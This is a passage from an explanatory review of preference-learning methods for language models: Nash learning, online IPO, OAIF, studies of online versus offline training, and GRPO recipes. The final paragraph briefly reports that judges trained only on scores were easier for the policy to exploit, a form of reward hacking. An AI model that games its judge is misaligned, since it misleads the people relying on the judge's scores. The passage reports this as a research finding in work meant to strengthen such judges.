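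Expanding the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2τ))², gives h² − h/τ plus a constant. The −h/τ term raises the probability of winning answers and lowers that of losing ones. Averaged over pairs from the current policy, it pushes each answer up or down in proportion to how far the answer's win rate against that policy is above or below one half. On these pairs, the h² term pushes in the same direction as the KL penalty. Together, the two terms increase the policy's win rate against its current version, minus τ times the KL divergence. The expected update is therefore the same as the self-play update in the regularized game, up to a constant factor, and the policy at which it is zero is the Nash equilibrium.

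Individual updates still differ because Online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both answers, while the self-play version of Nash-MD adjusts only one. Calandriello and colleagues prove that using both answers reduces the noise in the updates under a certain condition on the policy and the preferences.

Online DPO generally has a different target. Suppose the only answers are A and B, 80% of people prefer A, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and τ = 1. The equilibrium gives A a probability of about 57%, while online DPO settles at 80%. With two answers, the targets coincide only if people are evenly split. With more answers, they can also coincide in symmetric cases, such as rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, where the expected update is zero.

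### IPO-MD and its experiments

IPO-MD applies the IPO loss to pairs of answers drawn from Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies. For the same τ and mixture weight, it converges to the same policy as the gradient version of Nash-MD, though their updates differ. This policy isn't quite the equilibrium of the original game. Calandriello and colleagues prove that mixing it with the reference policy once more gives the equilibrium for a larger regularization strength, τ divided by one minus the mixture weight. With a weight of 0.125, this strength is about 14% larger than τ.

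They compared six online methods on summarization, using 770-million-parameter policies and three training runs per method, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons, the gradient version of Nash-MD in 62.1%, SLiC in 60.8% and ordinary reinforcement learning in 79.1%. Against the same four methods, IPO-MD won 60.0%, 60.8%, 59.4% and 77.8% of comparisons. Online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. The margins over reinforcement learning are probably inflated, because the researchers fixed that baseline first and then chose the other methods' checkpoints by their performance against it.

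Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the two IPO methods are closer to a Nash optimum than the others. The results support this only indirectly, since beating five particular policies is much easier than matching or beating every policy. Nash-MD also targeted an equilibrium, yet it did no better than online DPO, which won 52.0% of the comparisons between the two. Because IPO-MD and Nash-MD share that target, it can't explain the gap between them. The gap may come from the IPO loss or from tuning, which selected a τ of 1 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD.

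### Faster and more stable methods

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) try to reach the equilibrium more reliably. Their method takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy, which dampens the circling. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, which is eventually much faster than the 1/T rate of Nash-MD. Noisy updates add a fixed error but don't slow convergence. However, the proof requires a learning rate smaller than about one divided by twice the number of possible answers. A language model has so many possible answers that the guaranteed progress per step is negligible.

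In their test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the two best EGPO checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for online IPO. EGPO won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. The same model judged these comparisons and supplied the training signal, so the test measures how well each method did by that model's judgments, not whether people would prefer the answers.

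In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study online IPO for policies whose answers share parameters, as in a neural network. They prove that the last policy converges if regularization is above a certain threshold. Training may be unstable below it, but they leave open whether the threshold is a real limit or a product of the proof. They address this with Nash Prox, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The theoretical version of Nash Prox does not need this threshold.

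With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and a larger Gemma model as judge, Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4%. Online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8%, reversing the earlier summarization result. But online DPO diverged in a small artificial game built to violate the Bradley-Terry model. Targeting the equilibrium clearly matters when preferences are built to be cyclic, but online IPO had no such advantage in this language-model test. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the test because each configuration would have taken roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. For Nash-MD, most of the compute would have gone to sampling from the geometric mixture.

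### How often are real preferences cyclic?

How useful it is to handle cycles depends on how common they are, which these papers do little to measure. Munos and colleagues describe cyclic preferences in individuals as a long-standing research question and cite work going back to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969. Tiapkin and colleagues say that human judgements are often intransitive, but they don't give a rate for the data used to train language models.

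Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour in their judge. MPO, another Nash method, beat Nash-MD directly, even though it beat the reference policy slightly less often than Nash-MD did. These results don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference. The PaLM 2 results do contain a cycle, in which a Nash-EMA policy beat RLHF, RLHF beat self-play, and self-play beat the Nash-EMA policy. But each won only about 51% of the time, which is within the margin of error.

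A preference cycle between models would not prove that there is one between answers. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible comparisons. A reward model would still work here, since the best policy is to answer 9 every time.

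### Serving a varied population

Another argument for Nash learning doesn't depend on cycles. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well each method serves people who disagree. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the value they could have had.

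No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Comparisons show which answer people prefer but only partly how much they care, so populations with different needs can produce the same data. This limits how low a distortion any method can guarantee, to about 1.3 at β = 2 and 2.5 at β = 5. With enough data, Nash learning reaches this limit for any reference policy and KL constraint. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β for large β, even without a KL constraint. With a KL constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in β, or be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that RLHF serves typical users badly.

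Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee covers the population as a whole and can leave particular groups badly served. Nash learning gives everyone the same mixture of answers. In the earlier example with ε = 0.06, people of type 1 would get answer 1 about 36% of the time, though they always prefer answer 2 to it. A chatbot that knows something about its users can instead give different groups different mixtures. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that matches the population-wide guarantee for every group in a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

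## Does a model need to learn from its own fresh answers?

Nash-MD, online IPO and IPO-MD all train a policy on answers it has just written. This takes more work than using a fixed dataset, because the model has to generate text throughout training and something has to judge it. Two DeepMind papers from 2024 provide much of the evidence on whether the extra work is worthwhile.

### Feedback from another language model

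*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) proposed online AI feedback (OAIF). The lead author is Shangmin Guo, who worked on it as an intern at Google DeepMind. Zhaohan Daniel Guo is not an author. OAIF is a form of online training in which the policy produces two new answers and another language model, the annotator, follows a written instruction to pick the better one. The annotator judges the pair in both orders, and the method averages the scores, because such models can favour an answer for its position. A direct loss such as DPO, IPO or SLiC is then used to update the policy immediately.

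The annotator takes the place of a trained reward model. In most experiments, the policy was the extra-small version of PaLM 2 and the annotator was the large version. The offline models used the same losses but trained on recorded human choices. Human raters compared the models' answers on summaries of Reddit posts and on two sets of conversations, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They also scored each answer from 1 to 5.

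| Loss and task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Average score, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

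In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on AI choices 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO produced longer summaries, which raters tend to favour, but its summaries scored higher than the other methods' summaries of the same length.

Besides learning from fresh answers, the online models had a much larger model judging their work. When Shangmin Guo and colleagues replaced this large annotator with one the size of the policy, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO on summaries, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, fell from 82% to 36%. Human raters scored those two models almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46. On helpfulness, a small annotator helped a larger policy beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. The large margins in the table therefore depend a good deal on the annotator's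 quality.

A new instruction is also enough to redirect an annotator, whereas RLHF would need new human judgements and a new reward model. Shangmin Guo and colleagues tested this by asking the annotator to prefer answers that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". The average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last only just above the starting model's 3.19. The researchers expect the approach to work for qualities such as impartiality, but they tested only length.

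In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same three tasks with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Against a common reference, online DPO won 78% of comparisons on summaries, 90% on helpfulness and 84% on harmlessness, while offline DPO won 67%, 81% and 78%. On helpfulness, though, the online answers were more than twice as long. They also found that AI annotators agreed with people more often when scoring answers one at a time than when choosing between two. On harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with people 79% of the time when scoring and 56% when choosing.

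### The same preferences, used online and offline

Isolating the effect of fresh answers requires models trained with and without them to learn from the same judgements. Tang and colleagues designed their May 2024 study, which Guo helped develop, to meet this condition. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where users judge chatbots side by side.

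As in the GPO experiments, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair and stood in for human judgement. The offline runs trained a policy directly on these pairs, while the online runs used them to train a smaller preference model to judge new answers. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters, and both kinds of run used the IPO loss.

Tang and colleagues also used the 11-billion-parameter model to judge how often each policy beat a fixed strong opponent on 2,048 prompts. They compared these win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither the online nor the offline policies could win just by moving further from it. They tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for the offline policies but only one setting for the online ones, which gave the offline policies more chances to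 do well.

On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. Online training generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak. The difference in peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

Online training normally has an advantage in reinforcement learning, because a system that tries something new learns the true reward for it. But in this study, online training used no new judgements. Its preference model also became less accurate as the new answers grew less like the pairs it had learned from. One might expect training through this model to do no better than training on the original data, and possibly worse.

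### Coverage and quality of the data

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations. One was coverage, the idea that online training has more varied data because its pairs come from a changing policy. Over 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, it produces about 128,000 pairs. They saved all of these pairs, with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline.

Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the starting model, data and loss were the same. Training on them in random order improved little on ordinary offline training. Shuffling leaves the coverage unchanged but breaks the link between each pair and the stage of training that produced it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers apparently need to be recent but don't have to be brand new. Chat Arena was probably an exception,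 because even fully shuffled data came close to the online result there.

The recorded answers might also have been too poor to learn from. To test this, the researchers used the 11-billion-parameter model to label pairs of answers from the finished online policies, which had very high win rates. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly.

The sky example suggests why. If a strong policy writes two excellent explanations for a six-year-old, but the starting model would almost never write either, the judge's choice between them has little bearing on the answers the starting model does write. The result also conflicts with IPO's theory, which predicts that the trained policy will improve on the one that produced the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes the data policy can produce every possible answer, while a real one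 covers only a small part of them.

### Good classifiers and good writers

The third explanation was that offline policies may have been less accurate classifiers than the online side's preference model, and would write better answers if they classified better. A policy can act as a classifier through the log-ratio gap, h, and it classifies a recorded pair correctly when h is positive.

The preference models were indeed more accurate, at about 70% to 90% on their training data, while the offline policies reached 60% to 70% on the recorded pairs. The online policies wrote better answers but stayed below 50%. Accuracy also had little relation to win rate among the offline policies, so improving a policy's accuracy on recorded pairs is unlikely to improve its writing much.

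Tang and colleagues attribute the low online accuracy to training data that keeps changing. As soon as the policy makes progress on one batch, it starts to produce different answers, so it never trains for long on any fixed set of pairs. It still shifts probability towards answers that the judge prefers.

Offline training improves a model's writing less directly. The recorded winning answers became less likely in every run, and the drop was steepest offline. Offline policies often reached high accuracy by making the winners unlikely and the losers even less likely, which still improved their writing somewhat.

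Neither kind of policy could classify its own new answers significantly better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal IPO policy would classify its own answers perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

### The loss function and model size

The remaining explanations were that the gap comes from losses that compare winning answers with losing ones, and that it disappears in larger models. To test the first, the researchers switched to a loss that trains the policy to imitate winning answers and ignores losing ones. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they tested. On the third, Chat Arena, offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergence.

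With this loss, shuffled online data roughly matched online training, so coverage may explain the gap for simple imitation even though it does not for IPO. This finding would be hard to use, because collecting the shuffled dataset requires a complete online run first.

To test the effect of model size, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same preference model. With larger policies, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly, and they could not tell whether it would close. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of three datasets. The Chat Arena results were again unclear, with little difference between the online and offline 3-billion-parameter policies.

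### Data close to the starting model

If none of these explanations is enough, it helps to know which fixed datasets work best. Tang and colleagues compared four kinds of pairs, all labelled by the 11-billion-parameter model:

- the original pairs, which resemble the starting model's answers because it had trained on them
- one answer from the starting model and one from an online policy after 800 steps
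- one answer from the 800-step policy and one from the 4,000-step policy
- two answers from the 4,000-step policy.

Offline training did best with the original pairs or with pairs that included one answer from the starting model, and neither clearly beat the other on every dataset. A large difference in quality within a pair did not help when both answers were far from what the starting model would write. This is probably because data close to the starting model resembles the first stage of online training, when the policy has not yet moved far.

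Tang and colleagues call on-policy learning fundamentally necessary, but say offline methods need not perform worse. Developers can periodically generate new pairs from the latest model and train offline on each batch, which makes the process effectively online. The shuffling results support this, since slightly old answers worked about as well as new ones.

The comparison does not account for the extra computing that online training needs. It also used models that are small by current standards, and a model rather than people defined which answers were better. The tests are more convincing in ruling out several simple explanations than in showing how fresh answers help.

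### Does the separate judge explain the gap?

Online training in this study had two advantages over offline training: new answers and a separate preference model. Researchers have since examined how much the separate model contributes.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF with DPO in theory, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on what each model is able to represent:

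- If neither model is too limited, RLHF and DPO do equally well.
- If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Online sampling cannot always close the gap.
- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better.
- If both are too limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat them both.

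Shi and colleagues argue that when data is limited, a reward model has an easier task than a DPO policy. The reward model gives one score to a finished answer. The DPO policy encodes preferences in the probability of each token, so each probability has to reflect how well the answer is likely to turn out from there, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

They prove this for a small artificial task with two-token answers, where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d. The faster rate requires a method that searches for the few relevant features. A method that is practical to compute has a weaker guarantee, √(k log d / n).

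Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model match the theory. RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO won when they restricted the reward model instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, separate reward models predicted preferences more accurately than DPO policies, especially when there were fewer pairs.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) directly address the 2024 study in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They compare offline DPO with iterative DPO, which trains a preference model and then runs three rounds of DPO on new answers. In each round, the policy writes eight answers per prompt, and the preference model picks the best and worst.

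The separate preference model predicted the true preferences better than the DPO policy did, although both started from the same model and used the same data. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorize them all, but the preference model could not.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get this benefit without new answers. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the original pairs and uses its estimated probabilities to soften the recorded choices. The policy might learn that A would win 70% of the time, rather than only that A won. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. Better labels on the old answers closed about half of the gap. The other half may come from new answers or from choosing the best and worst of eight. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train and iterative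 DPO took 2.67.

These results show that the separate judge is part of the explanation, but the 2024 experiments show that it can't be all of it. The same preference model labelled the shuffled pairs and the online run's pairs, yet IPO still did worse on most datasets with the shuffled ones. The 11-billion-parameter model, the best judge available, labelled the pairs from the finished online policies, and those pairs hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues also accept that learning from the model's own answers is probably part of the explanation.

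Training on new answers can also make a model worse when the judge is poor. In another test, Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the training labels. Offline DPO still beat the starting model in 52% of comparisons, but iterative DPO won only 17% after three rounds, and each round trained it further on the judge's mistakes.

### What open libraries and laboratories use

The methods in these papers are available in TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists IPO among more than a dozen losses, with DPO's own loss as the default. EasyDeL and Cerebras also include IPO in their training libraries. TRL has an online DPO trainer as well, which Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* page credits to the OAIF paper. Both this trainer and the one for Nash-MD are in the experimental part of the library, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.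 These listings don't show how often developers use the methods.

Training on fresh answers is much more prominent in another form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* opens with a long list of GRPO papers and summarizes several recipes from 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic. The resulting model generated 600,000 reasoning samples for another round of supervised training, and a final stage of reinforcement learning targeted helpfulness and harmlessness. INTELLECT-2 and Skywork-OR1 also used GRPO.

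Most of this is weak evidence about learning from human preferences. A rule that checks a mathematical answer gives the true reward for anything the model writes, so online training has the usual advantage that the 2024 study deliberately removed. The recipes also rely less on the reference policy. Hugging Face lists a KL penalty weight of only 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and no KL penalty for DAPO, another 2025 recipe.

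INTELLECT-2 is a practical parallel to the shuffling experiment. Its contributors generated answers on scattered computers while training continued, so some answers came from slightly older versions of the policy.

For tasks without a checkable answer, the judge also needs updating as the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a policy with GRPO against a weaker judge, collect expert feedback on the policy's latest answers, and use it to retrain the judge before training the policy further. They cite OAIF as one of the forerunners of their approach.

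In their tests, stronger Claude models served as the experts. With a tenth as many expert judgements, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment experiments as well as it did when the expert scored every answer. Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with as few as a twentieth of the judgements. Judges that learned only from the expert's scores, without the written comments, were much easier for the policy to exploit.
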